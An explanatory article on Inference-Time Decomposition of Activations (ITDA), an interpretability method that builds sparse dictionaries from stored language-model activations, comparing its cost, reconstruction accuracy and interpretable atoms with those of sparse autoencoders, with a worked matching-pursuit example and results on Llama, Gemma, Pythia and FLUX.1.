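# Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA): a low-cost alternative to sparse autoencoders

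## What ITDA is and the problem it was made for

Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA) is a method for breaking the internal activity of a language model into a small number of parts that people can inspect. An activation is the vector a model computes for one token (a word or part of a word) at one point in the network. ITDA approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a dictionary. These vectors are themselves activations, which ITDA collects in one pass over a sample of text, keeping those that the dictionary so far cannot approximate well. Most research of this kind instead uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small neural networks that learn their dictionary by gradient descent over very large numbers of activations.

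Patrick Leask, Neel Nanda and Noura Al Moubayed introduced the method in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, which they posted on arXiv in May 2025 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July. They did the work within MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. They report that building an ITDA takes about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE, which let them build ITDAs for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight language model. ITDA generally rebuilds activations less accurately than SAEs do, though on some models it does about as well.

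### Activations, the residual stream and single neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a running vector for each input token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that vector, computes something and adds the result back. This picture of the transformer goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, the stream is 2,304 numbers wide and runs through 26 layers. The stream is the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Gemma Scope*, 2024), so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed about a token by a given layer.

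The simplest way to interpret such a vector is to work out what each of its numbers responds to. Researchers have had some success doing this with neurons, the individual units of a network, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

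Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and a common explanation for them is superposition. On this account, a model represents more features (properties of the text, such as being a legal document or containing a surname) than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap slightly. A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlaps do little harm as long as only a few features are present at once. Many features then affect each coordinate.

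The residual stream is worse in this respect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues see little reason to expect the stream's features to line up with single coordinates. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices to match, and get essentially the same output from the model.

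### Sparse dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

If features are directions, the job is to find the directions. Sparse dictionary learning is a standard way to attempt it. Given a large set of activations $x$, each with $n$ entries, the aim is to find a dictionary of $M$ vectors $d_1, \dots, d_M$, usually with $M$ much larger than $n$, such that

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i d_i$$

with only a few of the coefficients $a_i$ different from zero for any one activation. The short list of vectors and coefficients is the sparse code of $x$, and the number of vectors in it is its L0. With an L0 of 40, an activation of 2,304 numbers comes down to 40 dictionary vectors and a weight for each.

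The formula does not guarantee that the dictionary vectors are the features the model uses, so Lieberum and colleagues call the vectors an SAE learns "latents" and reserve "feature" for what the model itself represents.

An SAE learns the dictionary and a way of computing the codes together, in a network with one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

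The encoder, on the left, multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that turns most of the results into zeros. What remains are the coefficients. The decoder, on the right, uses them to add up columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and those $M$ columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts both halves by gradient descent to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

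The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser code.

The main variants differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. A ReLU SAE, the original kind, sets negative values to zero and penalizes the sum of the coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the $K$ largest coefficients, sets the others to zero and needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind in Gemma Scope, sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero, learns a separate threshold for each latent, and penalizes the number of nonzero coefficients. ReLU SAEs have a known defect called shrinkage, in which training makes even the coefficients that should be nonzero too small, because the penalty grows with their size.

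Interest in the approach grew quickly in autumn 2023, when Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied SAEs to language models and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

### What SAEs cost, and why their latents do not match across models

An SAE covers one site in one layer of one model, and it needs many examples. For *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a single layer of GPT-2 small, an early, very small OpenAI model, using 300 million tokens for each. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest SAEs, 16 billion for their widest and 8 billion for most of the rest.

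Computing each of those activations requires running the language model. Storing 8 billion of them from one site in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, and the whole Gemma Scope project filled about 20 pebibytes. The project trained more than 400 SAEs, not counting versions at different levels of sparsity, and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3.

An SAE can also have more parameters than the model it is meant to explain. The widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have 1,048,576 latents. The encoder and decoder each have one weight for every pair of a latent and one of the 2,304 activation dimensions, so together they have $2 \times 2{,}304 \times 1{,}048{,}576$, or about 4.8 billion, parameters. The model has 2.6 billion. An SAE with 16,384 latents on the same site needs only about 75 million, so the size depends largely on how wide a dictionary the researcher wants.

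A wide dictionary is useful because it can reconstruct activations more accurately. A common measure of accuracy is the cross-entropy loss score, the share of a model's predictive performance that remains when reconstructions replace its activations, relative to a baseline in which zeros replace them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues list a score of 0.915 for an SAE with 768 latents on GPT-2 small and 0.942 for one with 1,536, though the larger SAE also used slightly more latents per activation (39.5 against 35.2). Doubling the dictionary made much less difference for two Gemma Scope SAEs, which scored 0.983 with 16,384 latents and 0.985 with 32,768.

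Training an SAE does not always take billions of tokens. The comparison SAEs for Gemma in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) were trained on just under 50 million, although their inputs were first rescaled using a step fitted on 500 million. But broad, high-quality suites still take a lot of storage and compute. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. In the *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) call such suites costly compared with simpler tools such as probes, small classifiers that test an activation for one chosen property.

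Most academic groups therefore use SAEs that someone else has released. Leask and colleagues reported in their preprint that the largest models with openly available SAEs had 27 billion parameters. Researchers thus depend on a few large laboratories, whose priorities can shift. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team mentions that it has deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs, even as it releases a new set.

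The other difficulty Leask and colleagues start from is comparing models. Latent number 500 in an SAE is a column of numbers in the coordinates of one particular model. An SAE on a second model also has a latent number 500, but the numbering depends on a random starting point, so the shared number means nothing. Comparing the columns doesn't help either, because the two residual streams may have different widths. Even two copies of one architecture, trained on the same data from different random starts, can hold the same information in rotated coordinates.

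Researchers can get around this by learning a map from one set of latents to the other, or by building in the correspondence before training. McDougall and colleagues took the second approach for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They initialized each chat model's SAE from the base model's trained SAE and trained it further on chat data, which keeps the two SAEs directly comparable. Crosscoders, a variant of the SAE, take the joined activations of several layers or models as input and learn one set of latents for all of them. Either way, each new model requires more training, and starting from an existing SAE makes sense only where one model descends from the other.

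### From classical sparse coding to ITDA

Dictionary learning is much older than its use on language models. According to a footnote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024, it began as a model of how biological neurons represent the sparse factors behind natural images. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces the foundational methods for learning dictionaries with more vectors than dimensions to K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006.

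K-SVD alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and searches for a good sparse code for each example. It then holds the choice of vectors in each code fixed and improves the dictionary. The first step, called sparse approximation, can also be done on its own, with a dictionary from any source.

This division is easy to miss in an SAE because the encoder and decoder are trained together. Lewis Smith separated them in a short piece in Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published in April 2024. Smith discarded the encoders of trained SAEs, kept the decoder columns as a dictionary, and used an optimization procedure to choose the coefficients from scratch for each new activation. Smith called this inference-time optimization. The procedure was gradient pursuit, a relative of the matching pursuit that ITDA uses. Gradient pursuit adds one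 dictionary vector at a time, choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained, and readjusts the coefficients as it goes.

The procedure was mainly a diagnostic, because when two dictionaries go through it, any difference in the results comes from the dictionaries and not from their encoders. On a one-layer model, the optimized codes kept significantly more of the model's performance than the encoders' codes did at the same L0. Smith saw similar results at other sites and in larger models.

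More surprisingly, the best dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents per activation. It beat dictionaries from sparser SAEs even when the codes at test time were very sparse. Smith reached a similar conclusion with a simpler check, keeping the original encoder and discarding all but its largest coefficients. A randomly chosen dictionary of the same size did very poorly. So a good search procedure cannot make up for a bad dictionary, which matters for any method that skips training one.

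There was less evidence on interpretability. Smith inspected a few latents by hand and found no obvious difference between the two kinds of code. For one latent that Smith examined more closely, the encoder and the optimizer agreed well when the latent was strongly active but hardly at all when it was weakly active. Smith also warned that the comparison might favor the optimizer, because SAE encoders tend to produce many tiny coefficients that raise the L0 but contribute little. Google DeepMind presented the whole update as preliminary, like an idea a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

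Smith kept the SAE's dictionary, but mentioned that SAEs might be replaced entirely by also learning the dictionary with classical methods, an idea Smith did not test. ITDA also drops the SAE, but does not optimize the dictionary at all.

| Method | Where the dictionary comes from | How each activation gets its coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Gradient descent | One pass through a trained encoder |
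| Smith's inference-time optimization | The decoder of a trained SAE | Gradient pursuit, run for each activation |
| ITDA | Activations stored from a sample of text | Matching pursuit, run for each activation |

Smith discusses a serious objection to going this far. Anthropic's researchers had chosen SAEs over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm would find "features" the network does not use. A network seems unlikely to run a step-by-step search to read its own activations, so a direction that only such a search can find may play no part in the computation. Smith thought this worry applied much less to inference-time optimization because its dictionary still came from an SAE. ITDA's dictionary does not, so the worry applies to it more strongly.

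Each of ITDA's dictionary vectors, called atoms, is an activation the model produced on a known piece of text. This gives some reassurance, but only a limited amount, because if the superposition hypothesis is right, an activation is a mixture of many features, and an atom need not represent any single one of them.

ITDA also uses the known piece of text behind each atom to compare models. Each atom's label is a particular token in a particular passage, and it means the same thing whichever model processes the passage. Leask and colleagues drew this approach from separate work on relative representations, which describes an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples.

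## Building a dictionary, decomposing an activation, and the cost of each

Most of the work in ITDA is finding sparse codes. The method computes one for every activation in the sample while it builds a dictionary, and one for every activation that a researcher later wants to interpret. To build a dictionary, a researcher chooses a site in a model, a sample of text, a limit on the number of atoms per code ($L_0$) and an error threshold ($\tau$). The procedure that Leask and colleagues give then runs as follows:

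1. Start with a small dictionary, for instance the most common activations or a random sample.
2. Take the next activation $x$ and find a sparse code $a$ for it by matching pursuit, using at most $L_0$ atoms.
3. Rebuild the activation as $\hat{x} = aD$, where the rows of $D$ are the atoms, and compute the squared error $\ell(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$.
4. If $\ell(x) > \tau$, scale $x$ to length 1 and add it to the dictionary. Otherwise discard it.
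5. Remove duplicate atoms.
6. Label each atom with the prompt and token it came from.

Duplicates appear because the software processes activations in batches. If the existing dictionary reconstructs two nearly identical activations in a batch poorly, both can be added. The labels don't affect the calculations. Unlike an SAE, ITDA has no bias term, so the atoms must represent whatever all the activations have in common.

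Leask and colleagues call $\ell$ the mean squared error, but their formula sums over the coordinates without averaging. For activations with 8,192 coordinates, the sum is 8,192 times the mean, so anyone reusing a threshold needs to know which one it refers to.

### Matching pursuit, with a worked example

Finding the best code means choosing the best set of $L_0$ atoms, and a dictionary of realistic size has too many sets to try. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, chooses one atom at a time. It keeps a residual $r$, the part of the activation not yet explained, which starts as the whole activation. At each step it takes the dot product of $r$ with every atom and picks the atom whose dot product is largest in absolute value. It then adds that dot product to the atom's coefficient and subtracts the corresponding multiple of the atom from $r$. It does this for $L_0$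 steps. Because the atoms have length 1, the dot product is the coefficient that reduces the error most.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), a paper on SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder, restates classical results about the procedure. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen. The error falls with every step as long as the dictionary can still explain some of the residual, so one can change the number of steps later without rebuilding anything. A TopK SAE instead picks all its latents at once, as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Two overlapping latents can then both score highly for the same part of an activation, whereas matching pursuit subtracts the first atom's contribution before looking for another.

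For a two-dimensional example, let the atoms be $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the activation be $x = (1, 2)$.

| Step | $d_1 \cdot r$ | $d_2 \cdot r$ | Choice | New residual | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | $d_2$, coefficient 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | 0.16 |
| 2 | −0.32 | 0 | $d_1$, coefficient −0.32 | (0, 0.24) | 0.0576 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.192 | $d_2$ again, coefficient now 2.392 | (−0.1152, 0.0864) | 0.0207 |

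Suppose the threshold is 0.1. With an $L_0$ of 1, the procedure stops at an error of 0.16, so it adds the activation to the dictionary, scaled to about (0.447, 0.894). With an $L_0$ of 2, the error is 0.0576, so it discards the activation. Coefficients can be negative, unlike in an ordinary SAE.

The third step selects $d_2$ again, so $L_0$ steps can produce a code with fewer than $L_0$ different atoms. The repeat is necessary because the two atoms overlap, so subtracting some of $d_1$ worsened the earlier fit along $d_2$. In this example, each extra step leaves 36% of the previous error, so the error never reaches zero.

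Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this by refitting all the coefficients after each choice. In the example, it would reach $-0.5\,d_1 + 2.5\,d_2 = (1, 2)$ at the second step, with no error. Leask and colleagues are inconsistent about which version they use. Their pseudocode for building a dictionary calls the orthogonal version, but their main text and their pseudocode for decomposing activations describe the plain one. The choice matters for reproducing the method because a solver that leaves less error will usually admit fewer atoms at the same threshold. When Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues applied ITDA to the image generator FLUX.1 in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025), they used gradient pursuit, the solver from Smith's earlier work.

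### Threshold, sparsity and the order of the data

The size of an ITDA dictionary depends on the threshold, $L_0$ and the sample, whereas the width of an SAE is set in advance. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and smaller errors. A higher $L_0$ gives a smaller dictionary because more activations pass the test, as in the example. To get a particular size, one can crop a finished dictionary, as Leask and colleagues did for their comparison with SAEs, or build several at different thresholds, which is practical when each build takes minutes. Shabalin and colleagues found their threshold by such sweeps.

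The threshold is used only to decide whether to add an activation to the dictionary, and it does not cap the error on new text. It does not strictly cap the error on the sample either, because adding a later atom can change the greedy search's first choice and leave a larger error after $L_0$ steps.

The order of the data matters because the procedure never revisits a decision. While the dictionary is small, most activations fail the test, so the procedure adds them and keeps them even if later atoms make them redundant. Leask and colleagues think that data order "could be very important for auto-regressive LLMs" but leave the question to future work. In these models, each token's activation depends on the text before it, so neighboring tokens share much of their context.

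The paper's examples from Llama 3.1 70B suggest how unevenly the dictionary can draw on its source documents. Atoms 7,864, 7,878, 7,889 and 7,903 all come from one patent about a wiring-board component, and their excerpts overlap. If the numbers follow the order in which the atoms were added, ITDA stored dozens of tokens in a row from this document, although it stored fewer than 2% of the activations overall. Shuffling the sample would presumably have spread those atoms over more documents, but nobody seems to have measured whether that gives a better dictionary.

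Shabalin and colleagues tried three changes to ITDA, but none significantly improved accuracy for a given dictionary size. They limited the dictionary's early growth by accepting only the top few candidates. They also stored the residual in place of the activation, so that a new atom would contain only what the dictionary lacked. This gives up much of ITDA's appeal, which is that each atom is an activation from a known token. Finally, they pruned finished dictionaries with K-means clustering, which groups similar vectors. These results come from one image model, so the same changes might still help on text.

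### The threshold depends on scale

Multiplying an activation by ten leaves matching pursuit's choice of atoms unchanged but makes the coefficients ten times larger and the squared error a hundred times larger. A fixed threshold on squared error therefore requires much greater relative accuracy for long activations than for short ones, and an activation whose squared length is below the threshold can never enter the dictionary.

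*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that the residual activations of GPT-oss 20B, an open OpenAI model, are about 34 times larger than those of the smaller models it studies. At the same relative accuracy, the squared error would be over 1,100 times larger, so a squared-error threshold that suits the smaller models would be useless for GPT-oss 20B.

Activations also differ between tokens within one model. Many language models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few positions, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found that massive activations caused between 70% and 99.9% of the variance to lie along a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 97% to 3% when they left out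 the first position. They also trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. Ordinary tokens could likewise pass an ITDA threshold based on average squared error even when their reconstructions are poor.

One remedy is to standardize each coordinate of the activations and set the threshold on the fraction of variance unexplained, as Shabalin and colleagues did. Another is to drop activations with extremely large lengths, as the Qwen Team (2026) did before training its SAEs in *Qwen-Scope*. A third is to divide each activation by its length before the test, which turns the threshold into a share of the squared length. In the worked example, the errors of 0.16 and 0.0576 are 3.2% and about 1.2% of the squared length, which is 5.

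Even then, some bias toward long activations may remain if poorly covered activations tend to be long. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested a selection rule similar to ITDA's that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. The 1% of Gemma 2 2B activations selected this way were on average 29% longer than normal, and SAEs trained on them reconstructed activations less well than SAEs trained on a random 1%. This evidence is only suggestive, because they used the rule to choose training data for SAEs rather than atoms.

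### What it costs to build a dictionary

Besides the hundredfold saving in time, Leask and colleagues claim that ITDAs need only around 1% of the tokens that SAEs do. Their results support the token figure, since their ITDAs reached their best performance after 1.2 million tokens and the SAEs in the comparison had used hundreds of millions.

The measured speedup is smaller than 100 times, a figure that better describes the saving in tokens. Building an ITDA on GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on average. Training SAEs on the same model took between 2 and 8 hours on comparable hardware, depending on the size of the dictionary, which ranged from 768 to 98,304 latents. ITDA was therefore 15 to 60 times faster, which is still a large saving, especially for someone who needs a dictionary for every layer or for many checkpoints of a model.

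ITDA reduces time by a smaller factor than data because it takes longer to process each token. If the GPT-2 ITDAs also used about 1.2 million tokens, that is 250 times fewer than the 300 million used for each SAE, and each token took roughly 4 to 17 times as long to process.

SAEs may also need less data than the comparison assumes. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million activations with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million and generally very close at 25 million. So if only reconstruction matters, SAEs can achieve much of ITDA's saving in data.

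The latents, however, kept changing with more training. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents after 5 million activations had a close match in the version trained on 500 million, rising to 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28% and 47%. A researcher who wants to study particular latents, and not just reconstruct activations, has a better reason to do the full training run.

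### What it costs to use one

Matching pursuit, as Leask and colleagues write it, goes through the whole dictionary again at every step. Their dictionary for layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B has 17,939 atoms of 8,192 numbers each, and they used an $L_0$ of 40. Each token therefore costs

$$40 \times 17{,}939 \times 8{,}192 \approx 5.9 \text{ billion}$$

multiplications. An SAE encoder of the same size needs one pass over its matrix, or about 147 million.

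How much the pursuit adds to the total computation depends on the language model. Llama 3.1 70B does roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or about 70 billion, so the pursuit adds less than a tenth. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters and activations of 768 numbers. Pursuit with a dictionary of 10,000 atoms and an $L_0$ of 40 would take about 307 million multiplications per token, more than twice as many as the model itself. This is probably a large part of why ITDA's saving in time on GPT-2 is smaller than its saving in data.

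With heavy use, an ITDA can require more total arithmetic than an SAE. Training an SAE takes roughly five passes over a matrix for each activation, counting the forward and backward computations for the encoder and decoder, so training on 500 million activations takes 2.5 billion passes. Building an ITDA of the same size from 1 million activations at an $L_0$ of 40 takes at most 40 million. But each activation decomposed afterwards takes 39 more passes with the ITDA than with the SAE, so the ITDA's total becomes larger after about 60 million decompositions. This rough count excludes running the language model to collect the training activations, where ITDA still needs less compute.

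Matching pursuit can avoid most of the repeated work by storing the dot products between all pairs of atoms in a table. When it subtracts $c\,d_j$ from the residual, the residual's dot product with any atom $d_i$ falls by exactly $c\,(d_j \cdot d_i)$, so with the table in memory, each step after the first needs one multiplication per atom instead of 8,192. For the 70B dictionary, the table would have about 322 million entries and take up 1.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Leask and colleagues' pseudocode does not use this shortcut.

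### The Llama dictionaries

Llama 3.1 70B and 405B are too large to fit on a consumer GPU. The 70B model's weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Leask and colleagues collected 1 million activations with NNsight, a software library for reading a model's internals, and NDIF, a service that runs large models remotely for researchers. They then built the dictionaries from the stored activations on a consumer GPU, which did not need to hold the model.

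The second stage needs little memory or compute. A million activations from the 70B model take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Building the dictionary takes at most about 6 quadrillion multiplications, which a modern consumer GPU running near full speed could do in well under an hour.

Building a dictionary with ITDA takes little compute, but building and testing it still require running the language model. Leask and colleagues considered standard SAE benchmarks infeasible for the two Llama models because collecting the activations would have been too expensive, and they offered hand-picked examples of atoms as evidence instead.

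### SAEs on models of this size

The claim by Leask and colleagues that open SAEs stopped at 27 billion parameters was out of date when they posted their preprint. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released an SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). In April it released two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*).

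The claim is more accurate for suites that cover every layer. The Gemma 3 suite from McDougall and colleagues covers models with up to 27 billion parameters. The Qwen Team's suite, from May 2026, covers all layers of seven models, the largest with 35 billion parameters.

Training a single SAE on a very large model no longer requires a large laboratory. Delisle and Tan, two researchers at the University of Chicago, trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama 3.1 70B at layer 40, the same layer Leask and colleagues used. They needed two H200 GPUs and 5 million activations, each reused about 16 times. That is five times as many activations as the ITDA used, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions in the original comparison.

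At the top end, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (February 2026) describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire modified SGLang, a program for serving language models, to copy activations out without holding up the model. Goodfire ran the model only on existing text, which is much faster than generating new text. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens a second, and ten machines finished in about six hours. A simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire trained an SAE on them and used it to steer the model's reasoning.

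The same software would suit ITDA well because it records which token each activation came from, which is all that is needed to label an atom. At 14,000 tokens a second, one machine could collect a million activations in 71 seconds. It is less clear whether a million would be enough. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a useful SAE on a small model, but that a model like Kimi K2 needs billions because it encodes more concepts and finer distinctions. An ITDA dictionary would have to cover those too, and it can only store activations that appear in its sample.

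## How well ITDA reconstructs activations and whether its atoms can be interpreted

A cheap dictionary is useful only if it rebuilds activations well and people can tell what its atoms represent. To measure reconstruction, Leask and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss score. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The score combines three losses:

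$$\text{CE loss score} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $H^*$ is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations at one site, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace them. If these losses are 3.0, 3.4 and 11.0, the score is $(3.4 - 11.0)/(3.0 - 11.0) = 0.95$.

A high score can make a method look better than it is, because replacing activations with zeros harms the model so much. In this example, the loss rises by 0.4, so the model typically gives the correct token only about two thirds of its former probability ($e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$).

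### Reconstruction on Pythia and Gemma

Leask and colleagues built ITDAs for Gemma 2 2B and for two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. They used passages of up to 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. On Pythia, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than the SAEs. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give their values in the text.

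The SAEs had far more training text, but the ITDAs had already reached their best performance at 1.2 million tokens, so more text alone would probably not have closed the gap. A larger dictionary might close it. Leask and colleagues argue that ITDA needs so little compute that it can make up for worse reconstruction by using many more atoms, although they acknowledge that dictionary size also affects interpretability. Each decomposition would also take more compute.

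A fair comparison of data efficiency gives ITDA and sparse autoencoders the same small number of tokens. Leask and colleagues did this on Pythia 70M but state no conclusion from it. They also let the size of the ITDA dictionaries vary, because ITDA did not collect enough atoms from so little text to reach the size used elsewhere. The methods therefore also differed in dictionary size in this test.

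The paper's summaries differ in emphasis. The introduction says that ITDAs trained on a million tokens can match SAEs trained on hundreds of millions, while the arXiv abstract says that they "generally incur a performance penalty". The discussion section says more specifically that ITDA is worse at reconstruction and interpretability than recent SAEs such as TopK, but often comparable to ReLU SAEs. That fits the Pythia results but somewhat overstates ITDA's performance on Gemma.

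### Automated interpretability and sparse probing

Leask and colleagues measured interpretability with two tests from SAEBench, a benchmark suite for SAEs. In automated interpretability, a language model reads texts that activate an atom and writes a short description of what they share. It then uses the description to predict which new texts activate the atom, and is scored on its accuracy.

Sparse probing tests how well a few atoms can detect a human-chosen concept, such as positive sentiment. It selects the $k$ atoms whose average coefficients differ most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier on those atoms alone. If one atom matches the concept well, the classifier should be accurate even with $k = 1$.

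Leask and colleagues describe ITDA's automated interpretability scores as comparable to those of SAEs, but they advise "strong caution" about both this test and sparse probing. Sparse probing relies on coefficients meaning roughly the same thing in each method, whereas ITDA's can be negative and its atoms all have length 1. SAEs are also worse at probing than simpler methods, so matching them is not much of an achievement. Automated interpretability is in doubt because, in work the paper cites, SAEs seemed to find interpretable latents even in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Leask and colleagues left out two other SAEBench tests because those rely on assumptions about an SAE's decoder that ITDA does not meet.

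The ITDA paper puts more weight on its layer-matching results, which compare dictionaries from different models. These results help show whether a dictionary captures something about a model's representations, which it could do even if none of its atoms made sense to a person.

### Three atoms from Llama 3.1 70B

The remaining evidence from language models is three examples, which Leask and colleagues say they cherry-picked. They decomposed 1.28 million tokens from the Pile with their dictionary for layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B and looked at where each atom had its largest coefficients.

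| Atom | Labeled token and its source | Texts with large coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | "How", in a headline about the TV series *Luther* | Questions that begin "Q:How to" (4.33) |
| 16990 | "surprising", in a flattering web comment | A writer astounded that goats can climb (5.48); "3 Surprising Reasons" for the popularity of large floor tiles (3.93) |
| 17002 | "a", in an advertisement for homework help | Homework help (2.90 and 2.45); study support (2.35); help for businesses (2.13) |

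Atom 50 has the same coefficient, 4.331, on questions about trigonometry, web browsers and user interfaces, because Llama's activation at "How" depends only on the text up to and including that word, which is the same in all three questions. For the same reason, the TV series in the atom's label cannot have affected the atom. Readers can therefore ignore the words after the marked token in a label.

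The label is a good guide for atom 16990, which covers the idea of surprise as well as the word. It is misleading for atom 17002, where the marked token is "a" but most of the top texts offer help, often to students. Leask and colleagues point out that the label alone doesn't show whether the token or its context matters. To find out, researchers have to look at other texts where the atom is active, as they do when interpreting SAE latents.

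The evidence for atom 17002 is also weaker than it looks. Its two highest-scoring excerpts share their wording with the advertisement that supplied the atom, so they are little help in judging how it behaves on new text. Another of its top five excerpts is about software libraries and has nothing to do with homework, but it does contain "a)".

Leask and colleagues found that only about 7 in a million coefficients (0.000743%) were large and negative. Atom 50 nevertheless has several below −2, including −3.6 on a sentence about a detox that has no obvious connection to "How". A negative coefficient may just correct for an earlier atom that overshot in some direction, as in the previous section's worked example, so it need not mean that the text is the opposite of the atom's meaning. Small coefficients of either sign are difficult to interpret, as are small positive ones in SAEs.

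### One activation taken apart

To explain an activation, the atoms in its code have to make sense together. One of the paper's examples comes from a patent for a camera system. The activation is from the 30th token, at the end of the phrase "by obtaining information on". With an $L_0$ of 40, the listed atoms and their coefficients are as follows, grouped here by the source of each atom:

| Source of the atoms | Atom numbers, with coefficients in brackets |
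|---|---|
| Electronic imaging for financial documents | 8313 (4.22) |
| A wiring-board component and its insulating material | 7878 (2.76), 7864 (2.19), 7889 (1.08), 7903 (0.78), 7930 (0.65) |
| Frequencies scanned by a touch-screen terminal | 14123 (2.53), 14124 (1.37) |
| Clothing that fits the wearer's body | 4698 (1.58) |
| Mobile communication services | 12606 (0.82) |
| Preparing for labor during pregnancy | 5800 (2.02) |
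| Changes in walking with age | 5004 (1.19) |
| A programming question in Portuguese | 9268 (1.16) |
| Computers in education | 6083 (1.04) |
| Software documentation, tools and code | 15748 (1.02), 17194 (0.77), 5623 (0.76), 6929 (0.70) |
| Plant biology; circuit theory; implant surgery | 6258 (0.87), 15678 (0.85), 9362 (0.84) |
| A poll mentioning H&M; the motions of the Moon | 7231 (0.69), 14704 (0.64) |

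The four largest coefficients belong to atoms from patents or similar technical prose, so the code captures the kind of document. The pregnancy atom is relevant because of its wording, not the topic in its label. Its excerpt, in which the writer tries to "gather as much information on how painful labor might actually be", shares the phrase "information on" with the camera patent.

Such a link is harder to find for the Moon or plant biology. A plausible explanation is that each atom mixes information about topic, grammar and position in the text. When matching pursuit picks an atom for one of these, the atom adds the others too, and later atoms have to correct for them. Those later atoms would then reflect errors in the running reconstruction more than anything in the sentence.

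The list has only 23 atoms, although the procedure ran for 40 steps. Leask and colleagues omit atoms with coefficients below 0.0001, including all negative ones. The smallest coefficient shown is 0.64, so in the other 17 steps the procedure probably repeated earlier choices or picked atoms with negative coefficients. The list therefore shows only part of the sum that reconstructs the activation.

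### The image generator FLUX.1

Shabalin and colleagues tested ITDA on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that generates images from text prompts, using a version that can do so in one step. They concentrated on layer 18, about halfway through the model's parameters, where they compared ITDAs with TopK SAEs trained on 30 million tokens, each a patch of an image. At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the SAEs.

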